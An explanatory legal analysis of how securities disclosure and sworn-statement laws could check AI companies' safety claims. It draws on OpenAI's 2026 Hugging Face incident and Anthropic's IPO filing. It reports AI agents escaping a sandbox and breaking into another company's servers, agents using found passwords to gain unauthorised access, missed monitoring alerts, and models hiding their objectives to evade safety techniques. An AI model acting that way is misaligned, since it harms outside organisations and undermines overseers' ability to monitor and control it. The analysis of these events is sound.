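# Securities Disclosure and Sworn Statements as Checks on AI Companies' Safety Claims

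## Which safety claims are at issue, and what makes a false one punishable?

The companies that build the most capable AI models regularly tell the public how dangerous those models are and how carefully they build, test and release them. They make these safety claims in blog posts, published safety frameworks, testimony to legislators and, now that several of them sell shares to the public, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. Few American laws specify how developers must test a model, but much older laws forbid lying to investors, courts and officials. In principle, prosecutors, regulators and shareholders can use those laws against a false safety claim just as they would against a false claim about revenue. Whether they would win depends on what the company said, to whom, and what its people knew at the time.

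### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models ran as agents (programs that take many steps on their own toward a goal) inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. They found a way out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that the answers to the test might be there. Nobody had told them to attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

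OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. The technical report it released that August dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd activity in its research systems. Its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company told the public the next day.

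The same report lists earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert; the on-call staff investigated and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July a second alert led responders to a serious compromise of an internal system, which they took offline and repaired. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not understand what the agents' messages meant, and it concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

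California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November over the incident, gives a harsher account of the same weeks. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that by OpenAI's own admission the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The last allegation seems to conflict with the alert that OpenAI's own tools raised on 19 July, but that alert concerned OpenAI's research systems, and the link to Hugging Face emerged only after the two companies had compared notes. Both accounts agree that nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was going on, which is the most important point for a claim about monitoring.

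Who knew what in May and June is harder to settle. No court has tested California's allegations about those months. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI commissioned an outside review from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period does not include the earlier warnings.

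OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published seven months before the attack, said the company relied on "access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring" (egress controls limit what can leave a network). OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* had listed "comprehensive security monitoring" among its safeguards. California sums up the company's assurances more strongly than either passage does, saying that the tests ran "under strict control and with constant oversight". A defence lawyer would say that neither passage describes an internal test run, because the first appears under a heading about malicious use and the second is about physical infrastructure that OpenAI builds with partners.

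The wording matters because the public had little else to go on. California's 2025 law on large AI developers, SB 53, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to KQED, however, this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law exempts the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models under test reached real organisations. Outsiders cannot tell how often this has happened at companies that did not disclose it.

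### Five kinds of safety claim

Courts do not treat all untrue-sounding statements alike. It helps to sort safety claims by what would make them false, and OpenAI's public statements from before and after the incident include an example of each kind.

- Present fact: "Our benchmarks run in a highly isolated environment", wrote OpenAI (2026) on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended. Anyone with access to the systems can check a claim like this. OpenAI did qualify it, mentioning in the same sentence the one internal service through which the models could install software.
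- Past conduct: in the same post the company wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Logs and emails can prove or disprove that.
- Promise: OpenAI said it would publish a technical report "in the coming weeks", and on 26 August it did. Had it not, the broken promise would not by itself have been a lie. To call it fraud, a plaintiff would normally have to show that the company never meant to keep it.
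- Forecast: in December 2025 OpenAI expected the hacking skills of coming models to go on rising as steeply as before. A forecast can turn out wrong and still have been honest.
- Opinion: the company called the incident a "warning shot" in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An opinion misleads if the speaker does not hold it, or if it implies facts about its basis that are untrue.

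The first two kinds are the easiest to punish, but they leave out many of the safety claims people care about most, such as promises to pause development if a model proves too dangerous. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, as finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises. A company that openly withdraws a promise has not misled anyone about what it will do next.

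Real assurances tend to mix these kinds of claims, so a made-up one is more useful for comparing laws. Suppose a company says "all our internal tests run in sealed environments under constant monitoring", and this is untrue. This monitoring claim is a statement of present fact. Because of the words "all" and "constant", a single test with an open route to the internet makes it false, as does a single weekend when nobody was watching.

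### Material, scienter, puffery

Most of the relevant laws punish a false statement only if it is also material. In securities law, a statement is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it. For the crimes of lying to officials, a statement is material if it is capable of influencing the official decision, whether or not it did.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much these two tests can differ. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products, so a lawyer could argue that investors had no reason to care. But the company shut down the research model involved and delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and a state is now suing it. An investor would probably want to know about a monitoring failure that can have these consequences, though that is easier to argue after the event than before it. An official investigating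 how OpenAI tests its models would not need this argument, because the number of times agents escaped is exactly what the official is asking about.

Securities fraud requires scienter, which means an intent to deceive or severe recklessness about the truth. Honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness are not enough. In a large company this can be the hardest element to prove, because the person who writes the reassuring sentence is often not the person who has seen the problem. In OpenAI's account of May and July 2026, for example, one team had seen agents reach the internet, but the leaders who ran the July response did not understand what had been going on. If someone in the communications department had published the monitoring claim in June, that person might well have believed it. An investor suing over the claim would look for someone who helped make it and either knew it was false or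 ignored obvious warnings.

Puffery is praise too vague for anyone to rely on, and courts do not punish it. OpenAI's reference to "industry-leading security practices", in *Security on the path to AGI*, is close to a textbook case. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes another, from a video that Anthropic showed investors before it sold them shares. In it, chief executive Dario Amodei said that humanity could create "an age of miracles" if "we do this right". "Comprehensive security monitoring" is harder to classify. "Comprehensive" sounds like praise, but whether the monitoring exists is a question of fact. The claim that it exists is clearly not puffery, which is one reason a careful lawyer would delete it before publication.

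### The same sentence in five places

Now put the monitoring claim in different settings. The words stay the same and the legal risk changes a good deal.

If a company makes a safety claim in a blog post, consumer-protection officials can act on it if it is likely to mislead the company's customers. Investors and the SEC can also act on it under Rule 10b-5, the general rule against fraud in buying or selling securities, but they have to prove scienter, which means that the company intended to deceive or was reckless.

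The claim carries far more legal risk for the company in an S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes the company liable to people who bought those shares if the document contains a material misstatement. Buyers need not prove intent, so the communications employee's honest belief in the claim would not be a defence.

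A witness who makes the claim under oath at a Senate hearing, knowing it is false, risks prosecution for perjury. But committees do not always swear witnesses in, and companies make many of their statements to Congress in private. In August 2026 the chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for a briefing on the incident, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). Such a briefing usually involves no oath, but a separate federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly lie to federal officials even without one, and it covers Congress within limits.

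In a deposition, a witness answers questions under oath before trial, and lying again risks a perjury charge. But here the other side's lawyer asks the questions. That lawyer may have the company's internal messages and can spend hours asking questions such as what "constant" means and who was on duty on the night of 11 July.

On 30 September 2026, California served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or answers (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A company that repeats the monitoring claim in reply is lying to an investigator, which can itself be a crime. Official pressure does seem to change what companies say. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to the state's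 investigators but had disclosed 27 to the public. Yet the state also complains that the company's replies to its subpoenas amounted to "just a smattering of publicly available information". No law against lying covers a company that answers narrowly or not at all, because it has said nothing false, so the investigator must go to court to get more.

### Which companies have public shareholders

Rule 10b-5 covers private companies as well as public ones, because private companies also sell shares. Section 11 applies to an AI developer only once it has sold registered shares.

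Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta have traded publicly for many years. SpaceX joined them on 12 June 2026, four months after buying xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. In 2025, AI brought in $3.2 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue and had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). A false statement about how one laboratory runs its tests could be dismissed as immaterial at a company as large and varied as Alphabet, but much less easily at one that sells little besides AI models.

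Anthropic now has public shareholders. It announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1 (Anthropic, 2026). On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Every statement in its final registration statement, including the risk factors (the list of what could make the investment lose value), is therefore open to a Section 11 claim. Such a claim would be worth little for now, because the law measures damages from the offering price at most, and the shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). A lawsuit would become attractive if the price fell well below $83.

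OpenAI is still private. It said in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a public offering (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and as of early December its S-1 is not public. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until OpenAI goes public, nobody can bring a Section 11 claim over what it has said about the Hugging Face incident, though people who have bought its private shares could try a claim under Rule 10b-5.

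State officials can act before a company sells shares. City & State PA (2026) reported that in August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI may already have broken consumer-protection laws that many of them enforce. The main laws divide as follows.

| Law | Who may enforce it | Against which statements |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | The SEC; investors who bought or sold; federal prosecutors if the violation was wilful | Material falsehoods made with scienter in connection with buying or selling securities, in any setting |
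| Section 11 | Investors who bought the registered shares | Material misstatements in the registration statement, with no proof of intent |
| Perjury laws | Federal or state prosecutors | Knowing, material falsehoods under oath, as in sworn testimony or a deposition |
| Federal false-statements law | Federal prosecutors | Knowing, material falsehoods to federal agencies and, within limits, to Congress, sworn or not |
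| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive statements to customers |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The state attorney general and some local prosecutors; people who lost money or property | Business statements likely to deceive the public |
| SB 53 | The California attorney general | Materially false or misleading statements by large AI developers about catastrophic risk or about following their own safety frameworks |

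## What must AI companies tell investors about safety, and what have they said?

Laws against false statements don't apply to a company that stays silent, so it matters what companies are required to disclose. For companies that sell shares to the American public, the SEC's Regulation S-K contains most of the required topics, and none of its items is about AI safety. These rules cover a dangerous model only if it could cost investors money, and the company makes the first judgement about whether it could.

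### Four disclosure rules

Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to disclose its risk factors, meaning the material factors that make its shares a risky investment, and to explain how each one affects the company or the shares. The SEC discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them must put them at the end. If the list runs past 15 pages, the company must also add a summary of at most two pages near the front. The company includes the full list in its S-1 and in each annual report, and must disclose any material changes in its quarterly reports.

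Item 303 requires managers to discuss known trends, events and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. A company that reacts to bad test results can therefore have more to disclose than one that ignores them. Suppose internal tests show that each new model escapes its sandbox more often than the last. If managers expect to postpone releases as a result, and the delay would materially reduce revenue, they must discuss the delay. If they plan to release the models on schedule and expect no cost from doing so, Item 303 does not require them to mention the tests.

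Under Item 103, a company must describe material lawsuits that it faces or has brought, including proceedings it knows a government is considering. It can leave out routine litigation and damages claims of no more than 10% of its current assets. For each case, it must give the court, the parties, the alleged facts and the relief sought. OpenAI's S-1 will presumably have to describe California's suit over the Hugging Face attack this way, so when the S-1 becomes public, investors will be able to read the attorney general's version of events in OpenAI's own document.

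Listed companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports, and since 2023 the form has included an item on cybersecurity. A company must describe the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

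The rule fits AI incidents badly. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event, on or through a company's systems, that endangers those systems or the information in them. If OpenAI had been a listed company in July 2026, the compromise of its internal system on 5 July would probably have met the definition, and its lawyers would then have had to consider whether it was material. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because the agents worked through OpenAI's systems but did the damage on Hugging Face's. A lawyer could argue that the definition still applies, because it covers outside systems that a company uses for its own information and OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. An 8-K would not have revealed the attack sooner, because OpenAI announced it within a day of tracing it to its own agents.

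### Who signs, and what executives certify

A company's chief executive, finance chief, chief accounting officer and a majority of its directors must sign its S-1, which exposes them personally to suits under Section 11. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic therefore cannot normally file a registration statement unless at least one director chosen by the trustees signs it.

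The SEC does not vouch for the contents of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic had to print a warning on the cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that telling anyone otherwise is a crime. SEC staff do read drafts and send the company written comments, but they publish those letters 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect at the earliest, which for Anthropic means around the middle of December 2026. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff asked about any of Anthropic's safety claims.

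A public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every annual and quarterly report. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, each states that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. This certification applies to the whole report, so it would cover the monitoring claim if the company repeated it there. Section 906 of the same act requires a second certification and makes it a crime to sign it knowing it is false, with up to 20 years in prison if the signer acted wilfully. But the second certification is mainly about finances, so it would be an awkward basis for prosecuting someone over a statement about testing. A false certification under either section is not perjury, because neither is made under oath.

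The words "to their knowledge" could leave a large loophole, because senior people can fail to grasp what one of their teams has seen, as happened at OpenAI. The section 302 certificate partly closes it by also requiring the two executives to certify that they are responsible for disclosure controls (the procedures that carry information from the people who have it to those who write the reports) and that they have checked whether these controls work.

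In 2021 the SEC fined First American Financial, a title insurer, just under $500,000 for failing to keep its executives informed about a security flaw. The SEC did not accuse anyone of lying. The executives had made public statements about the flaw without knowing that the company's security staff had found it months earlier and left it unrepaired. An AI company could be in a similar position if its safety team sees escapes that its executives never hear about. But the penalty was tiny for a company of First American's size, and it would matter even less to one worth more than a trillion dollars.

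Anthropic's executives have not yet had to sign such certificates, because an S-1 does not require them. They will first sign them with the annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027.

### What no rule requires

A developer can comply with all of these requirements without ever publishing a safety test result. No SEC rule requires it to tell investors how often its models deceived their evaluators or escaped a sandbox, or whether it has a plan for controlling more capable models. Near misses are almost always exempt, because an escape that hurt nobody usually costs the company nothing. The closest existing duty is a 2023 rule that requires listed companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity threats to their own systems and how the board oversees that work. No equivalent rule covers the harm a company's models could do to others.

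A company must also add any material information needed to keep its required statements from misleading, so a general sentence about safeguards can create a duty to mention a particular failure. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Delaware law requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how well it has served that purpose and the people its conduct affects. Anthropic is a PBC whose purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, so this statement is the nearest thing to a compulsory safety report to its investors. But the company chooses its own standards of success. The business scholar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe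 effort and not results.

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, recommended new guidance on AI. It wanted companies to define what they mean by "AI", explain how their boards oversee it, and, where material, describe how its use affects their operations and customers. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was wary of writing rules for each new technology and preferred to rely on general ones. In January 2026 he opened a review of all of Regulation S-K to cut disclosure that investors do not need. Even the committee's proposal would not have covered test results or near misses. Its members were thinking mainly of companies that use AI, which far outnumber those that build frontier models.

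### What Anthropic told investors

Because so little disclosure was compulsory, Anthropic's prospectus was a test of how much a developer would say voluntarily. The public first saw the registration statement on 26 October, and Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared it effective on 18 November.

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing take up more than 90 pages. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Chakravorti says they make up about 30% of the document.

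The most quoted sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing is about human extinction. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Taken literally, Anthropic reported only that some people worry about what could happen without those precautions, which a plaintiff could hardly prove false. Anthropic did not say in that sentence whether its own safeguards are good enough.

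Anthropic was more direct on that question elsewhere, conceding that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" matter because a company may be misleading investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic also stated as a present fact that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

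Some of the most useful disclosures concern Anthropic's use of its own models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly performs its research, including safety research. If such a model were misaligned, pursuing aims its developers did not intend, it could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. Hiring more staff would not easily fix this problem for a company that relies on one model to help check the next. Mills reports that Anthropic also warned that models may come to work faster than human reviewers can follow.

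Anthropic then admitted that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This affects how investors should read all its other safety claims. If a developer says next year that its tests found no sign of misalignment, an investor who has read this passage should give that result less weight than it would have deserved two years ago.

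Anthropic also described past events. Mills reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, gathered more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond the tasks it had set them or tried to evade oversight. Logs could prove or disprove most of this, so an investor could expose a false statement here more easily than in the company's other claims. The incidents also show why the monitoring claim would be so rash in a prospectus, since a company that has just disclosed them could hardly say that all its tests run in sealed environments.

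Anthropic acknowledged commercial pressure, telling investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. It also told them that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, and that a catastrophe might cause more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. This is a fairly ordinary warning to shareholders about uninsured losses, but it also means that the company might be unable to compensate others for the damage.

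Keeping to a safety policy can also cost a company money, and the filing includes an example. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and has warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

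The most specific warning came a week later, in an amended filing. On 2 November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), mainly to add its third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the risk factors also contained new language about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published safety framework, which calls for stronger precautions for more capable models. Anthropic now said that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This means its models might soon speed up its own research enough to trigger extra safety requirements.

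No other developer could have copied that sentence into its own filing, so it is more useful than several pages about what advanced AI in general might do. It is also easier to check, because if it later emerged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 18 November, when the registration statement took effect, investors could ask why the company had written "may". It is unclear why the sentence was missing in October. Anthropic's estimates may have changed, or its lawyers may have reconsidered. The SEC's comment letters could show whether its staff asked for the sentence.

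### SpaceX, the older companies and everyone else

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public five months before Anthropic. Its list of risks, which starts on page 27 of its *S-1/A#2*, is about 38 pages long, much shorter than Anthropic's, though it covers rockets and satellites as well as AI. The warnings about xAI's chatbot, Grok, are mostly about what users can make it produce. The press report *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* highlights two optional modes, "Spicy" and "Unhinged", which have fewer safety filters. SpaceX told investors that these modes could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation, and that they carry a higher risk of explicit content, misinformation and sexual images of people who never consented.

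It also disclosed that, as of December 2025, it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualised images. Accounting rules require a company to record such a sum once a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. An AI catastrophe will not meet that test before it happens, so investors get a description of the risk of human extinction but no dollar figure for it.

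Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also develop large AI models, and each discusses AI in the risk factors of its recent annual reports. Microsoft warns that flawed training methods or poor practices could harm customers and society and leave the company liable. Alphabet and Meta write in similar terms about inaccurate or harmful output, legal claims and new regulation, and Meta adds that its enormous spending on AI may not pay off. All three describe the kinds of risk that come with a troublesome product line, whereas Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its list of risks.

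Materiality explains part of the difference, because AI models make up much less of Alphabet's business than of Anthropic's. But the technology is much the same, and a catastrophe caused by a Google model would be no smaller because the company is diversified. Readers can therefore learn very little about how dangerous each company's work is by comparing the length of their risk factors.

Most listed companies say much less than any of these. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Many of the passages were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

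The Conference Board, a business research group, found an even steeper rise among the large companies in the S&P 500 index, where 72% disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common risks were damage to the company's reputation (38%) and cybersecurity (20%). Both studies mostly cover companies that buy AI, so they are limited evidence of what a frontier developer would disclose, but they show how quickly a warning can become standard text. Once nearly every large company includes a paragraph about AI, investors can't use its presence to identify a company with a serious problem.

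### Do long warnings inform anyone?

An old complaint about risk factors is that companies write them for judges. A company that has warned of nearly everything can answer almost any later suit by pointing to the relevant warning. In 1995 Congress wrote part of this defence into law for listed companies by protecting many forecasts that come with meaningful cautionary language. That protection does not cover initial public offerings, but they are covered by a similar doctrine that courts had already developed.

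In a 2021 study of how judges and SEC staff assess risk factors, Cazier, McMullin and Treu found that they were less likely to object to longer and more standardised ones. This suggests that lawyers have good reason to recommend longer disclosures, even if these are harder to read. Anthropic's 69,800 words would take nearly five hours at an ordinary reading speed. The danger of the technology does not fully explain the length. According to Mills, the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words in its own filing, although quantum computers do not raise the concern that they will try to avoid being shut down.

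Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects more to the emphasis than to the length. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering matter, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. The sentence about existential risk fits his description well, since its only actors are the people who have the concerns, and Anthropic never quite says that it shares them.

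Chakravorti objects that the prospectus presents job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he has compiled with the charity Oxfam. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate statement of risks to the public, including who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

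His complaint is really about the SEC's Item 105, which requires a company to explain how a risk affects the company or its shares. Anthropic gave that explanation. The kind of statement he proposes would give outsiders much more information about whether the monitoring claim was true, and securities law doesn't stop a company from publishing one. But a company that did so would be making a list of factual claims that investors could sue over, when it had no legal duty to make any of them.

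The defence of long warnings is that almost no one has to read them in full. Mills published her account of the four models on the day the filing appeared, and Rijo found the new sentence about the Responsible Scaling Policy within a day of the amendment. Professional investors have analysts, and now AI models, to read filings for them. Research on ordinary companies also suggests that risk factors carry some information. Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks disclosed more about them, and that investors took this into account when pricing the shares. Hope, Hu and Lu found in 2016 that share prices reacted more to annual reports whose risk factors were more specific, naming more people, places, dates and amounts.

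That last finding seems the best guide to Anthropic's filing. A reader learns something new about the company from the passages on the four models, on declining measurement and on the scaling policy. A statement that safeguards may fail is true of every developer, so an investor could not use it to tell a careful one from a careless one. The warnings did not deter buyers, since Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had planned. That does not show that investors learned nothing, because they may have known about the dangers for years and decided that the likely profits were worth the risk.

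### Do companies say less elsewhere?

A second worry is that legal risk improves the prospectus but discourages companies from disclosing safety problems elsewhere. Anthropic gave this worry some support when it warned investors, in a passage Chakravorti quotes, that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A company that believes this has a reason to make fewer such statements. Developers have usually published the details of dangerous behaviour in their models in blog posts and research reports, and no law would make up for most of what they stopped publishing.

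Going public further restricts what a company can say. From the time it starts preparing an offering until the SEC declares the registration statement effective, the company must avoid publicity that might look like an attempt to sell the shares outside the prospectus. When Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it used an SEC rule that permits only a bare notice, and said almost nothing except that it had filed. These restrictions are narrower than many executives fear, because another SEC rule lets a company keep releasing the kind of factual business information it regularly gives customers. That rule should cover most reports on the safety of new models.

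Competition explains companies' retreat from their safety promises at least as well as liability does. If liability were the main cause, companies with public shareholders should have retreated furthest, but the Future of Life Institute found this retreat at OpenAI, which has never been listed, as well as at Google DeepMind and Meta. Alphabet also continued to publish safety evaluations of its models after decades on the stock market. Liability could still have a subtler effect if lawyers remove the most informative sentence from each report. Detecting this would require comparing what Anthropic publishes over the next year or two with what it published while it was private.

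In September 2026, two researchers spoke publicly while the company's lawyers were finishing the prospectus. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

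The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the decade. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said the risk from current models was low, a qualification most headlines left out.

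Journalists immediately wondered how the lawyers would handle this. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried to draft the risk factor. State of AI thought that Anthropic would lose either way. Using its researchers' language would give plaintiffs a signed admission that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous, but if it used milder language, one of its own senior scientists would be on record contradicting the filing. State of AI expected the company to describe the danger in terms of regulation, reputation and liability.

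It was about half right. Anthropic did use the word "existential", and it did so outside any discussion of regulators. But the differences from what Hubinger had written are easy to see:

| Subject | Hubinger, September 2026 | Anthropic's S-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the belief | "We", meaning people at Anthropic | People "within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns |
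| How likely a catastrophe is | Above 10% within the decade | Advanced AI "could" pose such risks if developers lack appropriate safeguards |
| Readiness for much more capable models | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Capabilities "may" advance faster than safety measures |

The last row matters most to an investor. Hubinger said that Anthropic lacks such a plan, which is a claim about the present that is either true or false. The company's version is a forecast that would be accurate whether it had a good plan, a poor one or none. A lawyer could reasonably leave one employee's probability estimate out of a registration statement. State of AI points out that a personal estimate about an event without precedent is a considered guess, not a measurement, and that other serious researchers put the probability near zero. But Nolan notes that chief executive Dario Amodei, who has to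 sign the document, has himself put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Hubinger spoke three months after Anthropic had filed its confidential draft, when the company's bankers would have wanted him to say nothing, so the episode does not show that going public silenced anyone. But Anthropic had issued no response when State of AI published its account. Liability may affect official statements first and leave individual researchers freer to speak, at least while their employer tolerates it.

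Hubinger's qualification mattered more than the headlines suggested. He was worried about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own more capable successors. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. In the amendment a week later, Anthropic said that AI might imminently be accelerating its research dramatically. Investors could learn from the registration statement that the company was approaching the kind of development its own head of alignment science feared, but his September statement that it had no plan for where that could lead was in a social media post.

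## When does a safety statement mislead investors in the eyes of the law?

Leaving a remark like Hubinger's out of a prospectus is not necessarily fraud. Much depends on what the company did say about the same subject. Courts ask how a reasonable investor would have understood the words in context. Most rulings come early in a lawsuit, when the company asks for dismissal and the judge must assume the investors' allegations are true. A ruling that a statement could mislead therefore only lets the case continue.

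### Silence and half-truths

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored oil and other liquids, including a fuel oil that is about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur fuel oil was shrinking, and its shares fell about 41%. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that Item 303, the SEC's rule on known trends, had required the company to warn them.

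In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a company does not violate Rule 10b-5(b) by saying nothing, even if another rule required it to speak. The Court called such silence a pure omission. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids untrue statements and half-truths, which leave out facts that investors need if the "statements made" are not to mislead them. An investor suing under it must therefore point to a statement. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he does not tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

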